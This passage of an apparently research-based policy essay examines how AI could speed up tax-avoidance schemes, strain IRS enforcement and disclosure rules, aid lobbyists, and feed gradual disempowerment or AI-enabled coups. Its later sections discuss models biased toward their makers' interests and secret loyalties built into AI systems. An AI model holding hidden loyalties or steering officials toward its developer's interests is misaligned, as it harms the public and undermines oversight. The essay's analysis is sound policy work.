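Promoters got around the 2022 law without needing AI. The National Law Review reports that several recent offerings involve donating the land itself rather than an easement, again at an inflated value. Congress's limit applies to easements, so it doesn't automatically block these donations. The 2024 regulation names them but only requires people to report them.

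An AI system could suggest dozens more variants of the deal in an afternoon, for example by replacing the land with artwork. The best model in Vals AI's tax research test took about half an hour per question, while the final regulation came 2,846 days after the notice. Comparing those times exaggerates the problem, because each easement deal also needed land, an appraiser, a charity willing to take the donation, and investors. AI might have saved the promoter a few weeks of legal work on each new version.

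Many variants would also fall under the existing regulation, which covers any "substantially similar" deal and requires that phrase to be interpreted broadly. Some commenters objected that this was too vague. The IRS (2024) replied that it needed the phrase to catch promoters who try to avoid reporting. However, this regulation does not cover artwork or, generally, any deal that offers a deduction of less than 2.5 times the investment.

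A promoter could stay under the 2.5 limit by offering a deduction of 2.4 times the investment, but at a 37% tax rate that saves only 89 cents for each dollar invested, so the investor loses money unless state tax savings make up the difference. Congress used the same multiple in 2022, applied to roughly what the partners had put in. A rule that limits how much a scheme can save is harder to get around by varying the scheme than a rule that describes its steps.

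AI's speed is more worrying for schemes that need little setup. A fund that already trades derivatives can switch to a new combination of contracts within days of a ruling against the old one. If officials need a year to respond to each combination, the fund can keep using ones they haven't yet ruled against.

### Getting people to report schemes

Governments use mandatory disclosure rules to learn about schemes sooner. The United States introduced the first in 1984, according to *Indicator deep dive* (Michel et al., 2026), an analysis for the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax abuse. At first only promoters had to report. From 2000, taxpayers who used a listed scheme had to report it too.

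In the United States, anyone who makes a statement about a scheme's tax benefits and earns more than a set amount from it must now report the scheme. The threshold is generally $10,000 for a listed scheme. If someone who uses a listed scheme fails to report it, the IRS normally has at least a year from receiving the information to claim the tax, even if the usual deadline has passed.

A new scheme isn't on any list, so the United States, Britain and several other countries also use hallmarks, which are features that suggest avoidance. For example, if an adviser makes a client promise to keep a scheme secret, someone has to report it. Another hallmark is a contingent fee, such as 20% of the tax saved. An adviser who explains an ordinary deduction has little reason to demand secrecy or a contingent fee. More specific hallmarks cover particular results, such as turning highly taxed income into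 lightly taxed capital gains.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recommended disclosure rules in 2015 but did not make them a binding standard, and few countries adopted them until the European Union required its members to. Michel's November 2026 analysis reports that mandatory reporting of tax avoidance is now declining while AI creates new challenges for tax transparency, but it does not find that AI caused the decline.

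A fall in the number of tax avoidance schemes reported may mean that people are using fewer schemes or that they have stopped reporting them. Reports have fallen under DOTAS, Britain's disclosure rules. The tax authority, HMRC, accepts that there is more than one reason, according to *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance*, a response from ICAEW, an accountants' professional body. Tax Policy Associates' *Criminalising tax avoidance* (2025) looked at a set of schemes that promoters should have disclosed and found that they had disclosed none. It argues that almost all British schemes are now "hopeless" in law rather than real loopholes, so their promoters can stay in business only by hiding them.

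Tax Adviser's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance*, from Britain, gives a more favourable account, describing HMRC as "overwhelmingly successful" in forcing schemes to register. Both accounts can be true, because HMRC can give a scheme a registration number when it suspects that someone should have disclosed it, and by then it has found the scheme without the promoter's help. A better measure would be the share of schemes that HMRC first heard about through a disclosure.

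### When nobody sold the scheme

Disclosure of tax schemes depends heavily on advisers, because one adviser's report can reveal 200 clients. If a taxpayer's own AI system designs the scheme, there may be no adviser to make the report. A $20-a-month chatbot subscription brings its provider $240 a year, far below the American reporting threshold of $10,000. The two general hallmarks don't apply either, because nobody demands secrecy and the fee doesn't depend on the tax saved.

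American taxpayers must still report listed schemes and anything substantially similar themselves, no matter who devised them. Individuals must also report many losses of $2 million or more in one year. The common trust fund scheme that o1-preview devised produced an $8 million loss, so a taxpayer who tried it would probably have to report it. The gap in reporting is widest for new schemes that shelter income without creating a large loss.

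Large companies have been able to use this gap for decades because their own tax departments can design schemes without a promoter. AI could let family investment offices, and eventually people like the dentist, do the same.

British rules cover more of these cases. HMRC's *Disclosure of tax avoidance schemes* explains that the user of a scheme, rather than a promoter, sometimes has to disclose it. The think tank TaxWatch (2025) opposed exempting self-designed schemes from a proposed criminal offence of failing to disclose, arguing that people were very unlikely to arrange their affairs into such a scheme without realising it. That may have been true when designing one took a specialist, but someone who asks a chatbot how to pay less tax and follows its steps might now do so unknowingly. TaxWatch also argued that if the law exempted schemes without a promoter, promoters would hide their involvement.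 AI strengthens this second argument, because promoters could now say that each client's AI came up with the same scheme.

Britain's newer measures mostly target promoters. According to LexisNexis' *Disclosure of tax avoidance schemes*, a bill introduced in December 2025 would ban the promotion of schemes with no realistic prospect of success and let HMRC impose penalties for non-disclosure without asking a tribunal first. HMRC also planned notices ordering other businesses to stop supplying promoters. These powers could put sellers of hopeless schemes out of business, but they would do little about a wealthy family that designs a plausible scheme and keeps it secret.

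### How many people the IRS has left

Even a complete list of schemes helps little without people to investigate them. The table shows IRS figures from an August 2026 report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, as cited in Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026).

| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
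| Audits started of people with income above $400,000 | 35,000 | 58,000 | 43,000 |
| Partnership audits started | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1 billion | $10.0 billion | $6.5 billion |

By January 2026 the IRS had only 17,517 audit and collection staff. It expected to spend $5.1 billion on enforcement in the 2026 fiscal year, down from $7.2 billion in 2025, because extra money Congress approved in 2022 had run out. CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025* reports that a House committee wants to cut almost $1.4 billion more in 2027 and the Treasury has recommended cutting another 2,000 IRS employees, mainly in enforcement.

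Partnership audits fell by two-thirds in 2024 even though the IRS was hiring, so staff cuts don't explain everything in the table. The inspector general also blames a reorganisation, staff reassignments and training delays. More money would therefore not have led to more partnership audits straight away.

Very high earners are still audited more often than most people. The IRS's *Compliance presence* gives an audit rate of 6.6% for people who reported income of $10 million or more for 2021, 3.9% for those between $5 million and $10 million, and 0.9% for those between $1 million and $5 million. Guyton and colleagues found a rate of about 17% a year for the top 0.01% between 2007 and 2013. The two groups don't match exactly, but the drop is too large for that mismatch to explain all of it. The 2021 rates include audits that the IRS began while it still had the extra money, so rates for later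 years may be lower.

The law firm Morgan Lewis argues that fewer audits don't mean less risk for big companies. Its *Corporate audits remain high impact despite lower audit counts* (2026) reports that a small number of corporate audits produced nearly half of the additional tax that IRS auditors recommended in 2025. The IRS has evidently kept some of its attention on the largest sums. But it doesn't necessarily collect the tax its auditors recommend, which large companies can dispute for years.

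### Which returns the software picks

The IRS hopes AI will make up for some of the lost staff. For decades it used a statistical score to rank returns for audit, but many audits found nothing. It now has two AI models that rank large partnerships and another that gives risk ratings to self-employed people, according to Accounting Today's *What does an AI-driven IRS mean for small accounting firms?*. Warning signs include low taxable income next to evidence of wealth, figures that don't fit the previous year's, suspiciously round deductions, and partnership profits divided in ways that make little economic sense. A person still has to review the selections.

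The article counts 126 "active" AI projects at the IRS in June 2025, but 61% were still in development, which leaves about 49 that were not. Early trials suggested the new models for individual returns picked better cases than the old methods.

The software can rank complex partnerships, but the IRS has few people to audit them. It didn't analyse every large partnership return for selection because it lacked the resources, and it largely dismantled a unit created to audit big pass-through businesses. It also lost 31% of its revenue agents, who handle the most complex audits, between January and May 2025. If one in five of the partnership audits started in 2023 uncovered a serious problem, that would be about 1,340 audits. To match that number with only 1,589 audits in 2025, the IRS would need to find a serious problem in 84% of them, which no selection model is likely to achieve.

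Tax authorities can automate much more of their checking when someone else has already reported the income. In 2025 the IRS closed 987,460 cases by comparing tax returns with reports from employers, banks and others, for about $6,000 each. A computer can compare two figures and send a letter, and since the 2025 tax year it can do so for cryptocurrency sales too. It can't do this for payments between one owner's partnerships, because no independent party reports them. International Tax Review's *A taxing week* says the French tax authority has used AI, with a person involved, to find undeclared swimming pools and verandas. Pools are visible in aerial photographs, but tax authorities can't use such photographs to work out what a partnership is for.

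So far, automated enforcement probably reaches ordinary people and small businesses more effectively than complex partnerships. We would know if the IRS published how many audits each model led to, by size of business, and how much of the resulting tax was upheld on appeal.

Wealthy taxpayers may also learn to avoid being selected for audit. A former head of the IRS warns in The Tax Adviser's *A risk framework for AI use in tax administration and preparation* that sophisticated people could exploit weaknesses in detection models. Explaining how a model works helps honest taxpayers challenge it, but also helps dishonest ones evade it. A taxpayer with enough resources might run ten versions of a return through a similar model and file the one that looks most ordinary.

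### How bank regulators limited the damage

Financial regulators had a similar problem with large banks that used their own models to understate risk. The European Central Bank spent about five years examining the models of 65 large banks, and the corrections raised their measured risk by roughly €275 billion. AI could help a bank build 1,000 models and submit the one that requires the least capital, so examining models one at a time may get harder.

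International regulators therefore also agreed that a bank's own models can't reduce its total measured risk below 72.5% of what the standard rules would give. If the standard rules require €8 of capital for each €100 of loans, the bank needs at least €5.80. This floor is crude, because it also penalises a bank whose loans really are safe. It was also slow to arrive. In 2007 Germany adopted the rules that allowed these models, but regulators didn't agree on the floor until 2017, and the European Union is phasing it in between 2025 and 2030. Once it applies in full, though, it will limit what banks gain even from models that no regulator has seen yet, much as the 2.5 limit does for easements.

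### Remedies that change the law

Legislators could have an AI system search each tax bill for loopholes before they vote. Liu and colleagues' small model rediscovered more than half of the known loopholes in their test, so such searches would probably find some real ones. Officials could test the system on the 36 schemes that Blair-Stanek and colleagues collected.

But advisers can run the same search as soon as a bill is public. The government gains only if legislators allow time to fix what the search finds, and Congress passed the 2017 tax law about seven weeks after it was introduced. Some legislators may also want the gap to stay open. And a search of the text would probably have missed the easement scheme, because the deduction was reasonably worded and the abuse was in the appraisals.

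A general anti-avoidance rule disallows arrangements that people make mainly to avoid tax, even if no specific rule forbids them. Britain's 2013 rule applies only when nobody could reasonably regard an arrangement as a reasonable course of action. In 2010 Congress wrote a related test into American law. Where it applies, a transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position in some way besides tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax.

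These rules are the best legal answer to a scheme that nobody foresaw, since officials can use them against thousands of AI-designed variants without waiting for a new law. They would probably defeat many of the schemes in the experiments. However, officials have to apply them case by case, and a well-resourced user can fight each case for years. Honest businesses also dislike not knowing what the rules allow. Judges sometimes refuse to look past the wording of the law, as the appeals court did in *Summa Holdings*, where Congress had deliberately created both tax breaks. AI could also help taxpayers invent a business purpose, although an auditor can check whether the business ever did what the documents describe.

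Simpler law would leave fewer combinations of legal authorities to search. If Congress halved the number of authorities from 100,000 to 50,000, the number of pairs would fall by three-quarters and the number of groups of three by seven-eighths. Simplicity would also help people who miss out on tax credits because the paperwork confuses them. But most deductions have defenders, and some of the complexity exists to stop avoidance. The 2022 limit on easement deductions came with three exceptions, for land held for three years, family partnerships and historic buildings. Without them, the law would have been shorter but would have denied deductions to some genuine donors.

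### Remedies that change what officials know and who helps

Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed a duty to report schemes found with non-public AI tools, which would cover an accounting firm's secret search tool. But the IRS can't easily tell how someone got an idea, and a tool that is private this year may have a public equivalent the next. A duty to report every use of AI would be worse. Most practitioners in Blue J and CPA.com's survey already used AI every week, so officials would receive too many reports to spot the important ones.

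Reporting rules would work better if they were based on results. A taxpayer might have to report any arrangement that produces a tax loss much larger than the money actually lost, whether a person or an AI devised it. The existing rule for large losses works roughly this way, but its $2 million threshold misses people who use smaller schemes. A lower threshold would catch more schemes, but it would also burden more people whose losses were real.

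IRS figures support hiring more specialists. Revenue from audits rose 41% in the year when staff numbers jumped, and audits of high earners rose by two-thirds. The agency also needs people to investigate what its AI flags. But it takes years to train an auditor for complex partnerships, private firms pay experts far more, and a later Congress can cut the money again. More auditors would also send more cases to the same 19 Tax Court judges, so the government would have to pay for more judges as well.

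AI companies could also refuse to help with aggressive tax avoidance, as they already do with some requests about hacking and biology. Only a few companies sell the strongest models, which makes this easier than policing thousands of advisers. But most avoidance isn't a crime, and a student, a legislator and a tax official might all ask the same question as someone planning a scheme. A filter might also fail to recognise a scheme, just as Liu and colleagues' model often failed to recognise loopholes it had found itself.

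Refusals might even widen the gap, because a large accounting firm could negotiate different terms or run a downloadable model on its own computers, while the dentist would be refused. The case for refusing to help with evasion, such as backdating a contract, is stronger because the law is clear and the user usually has to describe the deceit.

### Signs that the authorities are falling behind

The number of open schemes depends on how many appear each year and how long each one lasts:

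**open schemes = new schemes per year × average life in years**

If ten schemes appear each year and each lasts eight years, about 80 are open at any time. If AI doubles the number of new ones, officials have to close them in four years to keep the total at 80. Nobody can count secret schemes directly, but a tax authority could estimate their average life by recording the first tax year each scheme it finds was used and the date it stopped working. If schemes last longer while auditors find more new ones each year, the authority is falling behind. A rise in the share of schemes that first come to light through an audit or a leak, rather than disclosure, would also suggest this.

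Total enforcement revenue is a poor guide to how well the IRS can respond. The IRS brought in $93.8 billion in 2025, only 5% below its record, but 87% of that was tax it already knew people owed. Revenue from audits fell 35%. Even audit revenue lags, because audits take years to finish, so the effects of the 2025 cuts may not show fully until late in the decade. We can't infer much about other schemes from the IRS's success in easement cases, because promoters advertised easement deals widely and the IRS knew what to look for.

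To find out who benefits from delays in closing schemes, the authority would have to publish separate closure times for schemes sold to many people and schemes designed for one client. Otherwise, the average time could fall just because officials were closing mass-market schemes faster.

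## Tracing the effect on concentration of power

If tax authorities fall behind, wealthy people keep more of what they save through loopholes. These savings increase their power only if they accumulate into a larger share of the country's wealth, leave the government too short of money to do its job, or pay for influence over the rules. AI developers have the further advantage of being able to use the strongest systems before anyone else.

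### What one extra percentage point does

If someone invests $10 million for 30 years and spends none of it, it grows to $43.2 million at 5% a year and to $57.4 million at 6%, about a third more. The table shows the effect of other returns. The last column is for a rich group that starts with 20% of a country's wealth, while everyone else's wealth grows at 5%.

| The group's yearly return | $10 million after 30 years | Extra compared with 5% | The group's share of all wealth after 30 years |
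|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | $43.2 million | – | 20.0% |
| 5.1% | $44.5 million | 3% | 20.5% |
| 5.5% | $49.8 million | 15% | 22.4% |
| 6.0% | $57.4 million | 33% | 24.9% |
| 7.0% | $76.1 million | 76% | 30.6% |

A scheme has this effect only if it saves money every year. A one-time saving of $100,000 makes a $10 million fortune 1% larger, and 30 years later the fortune is still only 1% larger than it would have been.

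On the figures for the invented scheme, which saves 20 cents per dollar of income, owning something to shelter matters much more than having the better AI. A business worth $10 million that earns 6% a year has $600,000 of income, so the scheme saves its owner $120,000 a year, or 1.2% of the business's value. A dentist who uses the same scheme gets the same percentage boost on a smaller practice. If the richer owner pays for a longer AI search and finds a scheme that saves 23 cents, that adds $18,000 a year, or 0.18 percentage points. After 30 years, the better scheme would leave the fortune about 5% larger than the original scheme would.

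### Whether the rich really earn more

*Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) used Norwegian tax records from 2004 to 2015 to compare the returns richer and poorer people earned on their wealth. Norway had a wealth tax, so the records covered most of what people owned, including private businesses. People at the 90th percentile of net worth earned an annual return 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th percentile before tax, and 10 points higher after tax.

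Those gaps are so large mainly because people at the 10th percentile owed more than they owned, and interest on debt made their returns negative. For financial assets alone, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles was 1.6 percentage points. Richer people still earned more after Fagereng and colleagues adjusted for how much each person's returns varied, so the gap wasn't only a reward for taking risks. An extra percentage point a year is therefore a realistic advantage.

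It is less clear that expertise produces this advantage. Banks paid higher interest on larger deposits, and getting that higher rate takes no skill. Among people with similar wealth and investments, those who had studied economics or business earned only about 0.1 percentage points more. At the top, much of the increase in returns came from private businesses, which earned an average of 10.4% a year, compared with 0.8% for safe financial assets.

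Tax narrowed the gap in returns between richer and poorer people, partly because people in debt could deduct their interest and the rich paid the wealth tax. Avoidance could widen the gap again, but the study didn't measure it, and its data end long before today's AI. The study shows that richer people's wealth can grow faster, but it doesn't show that loopholes are the reason.

### What lost revenue does to the state

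*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. That is roughly 1.4% of federal revenue that year. Microsoft's effective federal tax rate was 2.4% and Amazon's was 1.4%, compared with the official corporate rate of 21%.

These figures are weak evidence that companies are exploiting loopholes, because Congress deliberately lets companies deduct the cost of new equipment immediately instead of over several years, and companies that build data centres buy a lot of equipment. Some of the $75 billion is also tax that the companies will pay later.

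A government that loses revenue can borrow or tax something else, so the loss doesn't automatically weaken it. The IRS has fewer auditors because politicians cut its staff and budget, not because avoidance left the treasury unable to pay them. There is better evidence for the reverse, that a weaker tax authority makes avoidance safer.

The danger could grow if AI replaces many workers. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali, and the law taxes income from capital more lightly. Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 of national income and pay 25% in tax, while owners receive $40 and pay 15%. The government collects $21. If owners avoid a third of their tax, it loses $2. Now suppose AI shifts $20 from workers to owners. The government collects only $19 even without avoidance, and it loses $3 if owners again avoid a third of their tax. Avoidance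 does more damage because a larger share of national income goes to owners, who can rearrange their income to reduce their tax.

### How AI could help lobbyists write the rules

People with enough influence can ask a legislator to create a loophole instead of having to find one. The political scientist Amy McKay calls small pieces of proposed law that serve a narrow interest "microlegislation". She studied 564 amendments that a Senate committee considered in 2009 for the Obamacare health-care law, along with the positions of 866 lobbying groups. Some of the lobbyists' comments had gone directly into amendments, and those amendments were more likely to pass if the groups had given money to senators on the committee.

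In *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (Schneier on Security, 2023), Nathan Sanders and Schneier describe how AI could do most of this work. First, a language model would draft a huge number of small changes to a bill and predict whether a reader would notice that they matter. An economic model would then estimate how much each change is worth to the client. Finally, a program trained on past votes, donations and alliances would work out which legislators to approach and how to persuade them. Human lobbyists would still have to supply personal access and money, so Sanders and Schneier expected the benefits to go mainly to people who already had both.

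For example, suppose lobbying for a clause costs $500,000, including $200,000 for research and drafting, and has a 5% chance of success. It is worth trying only if the clause would bring in more than $10 million. If AI makes the research and drafting free, the break-even value falls to $6 million. Large companies can then pursue more clauses, while a small firm that stands to gain $200,000 would still lose money on average by trying. The change could be greater in state and local politics where, as Sanders and Schneier point out, winning a seat costs far less and one donor can have a lot of influence.

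Schneier told The Washington Times (2023) that he expected lobbyists to use such tools first on tax and regulatory law, because the financial rewards there are large.

### What people have been doing with AI since then

AI is now common in American lawmaking. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that an aide pasted a chatbot's answer into a summary of an amendment to a defence bill and left in the words "Claude responded". Another aide said he used Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. House guidance allows AI to help with drafting but not to finalise legislation. Most of the staff interviewed didn't know the rules, and nobody could name anyone whom either chamber had disciplined for breaking them.

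Outside groups also use chatbots to draft bills, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. Someone who has advised the House's legislative lawyers said the lawyers spend longer fixing AI drafts than they would writing the bills themselves. A former head of their office said AI struggles to tell whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Such an error could create an unintended loophole.

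No bill that either chamber has voted on has turned out to be entirely AI-written. That is only mildly reassuring, since a clause that grants a favour may be one sentence long. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker analysed the Congressional Record and bills and found that AI use was widespread but had no effect on the policies that members proposed. He looked for changes in the ideology of legislation, so he would probably have missed a small favour to one company.

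The documented cases show people using AI to write laws, but not wealthy clients using it to get secret favours. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that policy staff in Vermont were worried about lobbyists submitting AI-drafted amendments. Monique Priestley, the state legislator who described those worries, didn't know of any lobbyist who had done so.

The closest case is from June 2025, when an air-quality board in Southern California voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Before the vote, the board received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that officials asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had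 written the comments. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the messages.

The evidence doesn't fully support the headline. CiviClick didn't explain how it had used AI, and the consultant who ran the campaign didn't say who had paid for it. Dozens of local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Supporters of the rules asked for a fraud investigation, but Canary Media reported in March 2026 that prosecutors had not formally opened one. The case does show that someone can flood a regulator with comments that appear to come from the public. The board usually gets fewer than a dozen comments on an agenda item.

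Total lobbying is a poor measure of AI's effect. Spending on federal lobbying reached about $5.3 billion in 2025, and filings about taxation rose 20%, according to Bloomberg Government (2026). But Congress passed a major tax law that year, which would have attracted lobbyists with or without AI. A better test would compare how many amendments benefit a single company, and how often those amendments pass, before and after lobbyists adopted AI.

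### What AI companies could do with their head start

AI companies have the best tools and growing political influence. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). In *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) write that AI companies and their supporters spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections.

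Even a three-month lead could matter if Congress is writing a tax bill at the time, because a company could use its model to devise a clause that stays in the law for decades.

There is no public evidence that an AI company has used an unreleased model in this way. The leading specialist companies also have little to gain from tax loopholes at the moment. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't make a profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. They have more to gain from influencing regulation of their own products.

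Legislators ask chatbots for advice about laws that affect AI companies, so a company could also gain influence by training its model to favour its own interests. Priestley told McQue that she worries about this, although when she asked a model about the dangers of AI, it gave her evidence that the technology was risky. One conversation can't rule out a subtler bias, but researchers could test for one by asking several companies' models to assess the same bill.

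### Losing influence slowly

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the public could lose power without anyone seizing it. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do most of the work, these institutions can neglect people without suffering for it. People might still vote, but they could no longer put pressure on a government by going on strike or refusing to carry out its orders.

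Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue and can therefore ignore their citizens. They also expect problems in one part of society to spread to others. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing workers can lobby for policies that help it replace more of them. They argue that people's loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible" and might end in human extinction if people lost control of the resources they need to live.

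People would lose influence if nobody needed their work, even if every company paid all its taxes and followed every rule. Exploiting rules could speed up this loss by giving companies more money for lobbying and by making laws too complicated for people to understand without AI.

Tax avoidance could even slow one part of the process by keeping governments dependent on the taxes citizens pay. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less need of its citizens. If most citizens have lost their wages, though, a government that can't tax those profits may end up short of money while the companies are rich.

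Rule exploitation would concentrate power among the wealthy, but Kulveit and colleagues think much of that power could pass to AI systems, leaving even the wealthy with less. Growing inequality is therefore weak evidence for their prediction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their account and similar ones for omitting some of the mechanisms needed to drive such a gradual shift. Researchers can already study one mechanism, lobbying, but evidence that companies buy favourable laws wouldn't show that humanity as a whole is losing control.

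### Seizing power suddenly

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about how a small group could use AI to take over a country. Even dictators currently need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to obey. AI that is better than the top human experts at planning, cyberattacks and weapons development could remove that obstacle. The danger would be greater if leaders had AI workers loyal only to them, if someone had secretly built such loyalties into widely used systems, or if only a few people had access to the most dangerous capabilities.

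According to *AI-enabled coups*, the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI are the leaders of top AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Most of them wouldn't need a tax scheme to pay for it, since they already control an army, a government or a leading AI company. Anyone attempting a coup is also willing to break the law, so they don't need a legal loophole.

Loopholes could still help with the preparations. A president might use a vague emergency law to put AI systems under personal command, or a company might lobby for an exemption from the inspections that would reveal a hidden loyalty. These uses depend on gaps in security and constitutional law, which are a separate problem from how much tax wealthy people pay.

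The remedies also differ, since hiring more tax auditors would do almost nothing to prevent a coup. To prevent one, Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to check their systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest models with several independent groups, and they want governments to buy AI from more than one supplier. Wider access could also reduce wealthy taxpayers' advantage, but the other measures would have almost no effect on tax avoidance.

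### Reasons to expect less damage

Most very large fortunes come from owning successful companies. Fagereng and colleagues note that a large majority of the wealthiest people are entrepreneurs. A founder's shares can grow a thousandfold, from $1 million to $1 billion, and no tax scheme can produce a comparable gain. Loopholes are therefore unlikely to explain who becomes a billionaire.

Loopholes may explain how long a fortune lasts better than how it was made, because taxes and spending would otherwise wear it down over generations. But some companies also grow by exploiting rules, as the large German banks did with their own risk models. In such cases, owning a successful firm and using a loophole are overlapping explanations for the owner's wealth.

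Governments can also respond by raising taxes. Ramzanali lists 34 options, including taxes on AI companies' revenue and on the tokens that their models process. A company can shift its profits between countries on paper, but it is harder to hide how many tokens it sold to customers in the United States. The paper also cites a poll in which 64% of voters in closely contested states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. Popular support may not be enough, since the carried interest tax break has survived several administrations that wanted to end it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people come to depend on government payments funded by AI, the government gains power over them.

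Wealthy people and companies don't all want the same thing, either. In 2013, Microsoft's lobbyists were behind a Massachusetts bill to protect schoolchildren's data, which would have kept Google Docs out of classrooms. Google had good reason to point this out. Such rivalry can expose a hidden clause, but it offers less protection when the rivals' interests align, as Microsoft's and Google's do when Congress lets them deduct the cost of data-centre equipment immediately.

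AI could also help people who want to expose such clauses. Priestley uses it to check what lobbyists tell her during committee hearings, and told The Economist (2026), "I've actually caught lobbyists in lies". This could be very useful to legislators with few staff. Noveck (2025) told Congress that its committees had about 40% fewer staff than in 1980. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Write Complex Laws* points out that lobbyists offer free research and drafting to legislators who lack expertise. A legislator who can get that help from AI has less reason to accept it from lobbyists.

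The House already has software that shows how a bill would change existing law. A journalist could give that comparison to an AI system and ask which companies would benefit. But someone has to do this before the vote and persuade other people to care about the answer. In California, reporters used public records to reveal where the comments had come from, but by then the board had rejected the rules.

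### What would make the change hard to reverse

The claim that AI will increase inequality is much easier to support than the claim that nobody will be able to undo it. In the table of returns, one extra point a year raises the rich group's share of wealth from 20% to about 25% over 30 years. That is a large change, but a later government could tax it away. The United States raised its top income tax rate from 25% in 1931 to 63% in 1932, and to 94% by 1944. It took a depression and a world war to do this, so we shouldn't assume a reversal would be easy. More recently, governments made foreign bank accounts much harder to hide, although rich people had used them for decades.

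The change would be nearly permanent only if the people who gained from it could keep blocking attempts to correct it, even after their opponents won elections. They would need lasting control over the legislature, the courts or the officials who enforce the law. They would also have to stay united, or at least prevent any rival from siding with the public. And the public would have to lose its other sources of pressure, such as strikes and the refusal of soldiers and officials to obey.

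Current evidence falls well short of this. Lobbyists can protect particular rules for decades, but Congress ended most syndicated easement deductions. American companies and the government still need millions of workers, and most federal revenue comes from taxing labour.

Exploiting tax and financial rules therefore doesn't look like a catastrophic risk by itself. It could contribute to one if AI also made most people's work unnecessary or gave a small group control over the police and army. Falling tax revenue from wages would be an early sign that work was becoming unnecessary, especially if legislators repeatedly failed to pass taxes on AI profits that most voters supported. Tracking who can give orders to military and police AI systems, and whether anyone else can stop them, would be more useful for detecting whether a small group was gaining control.
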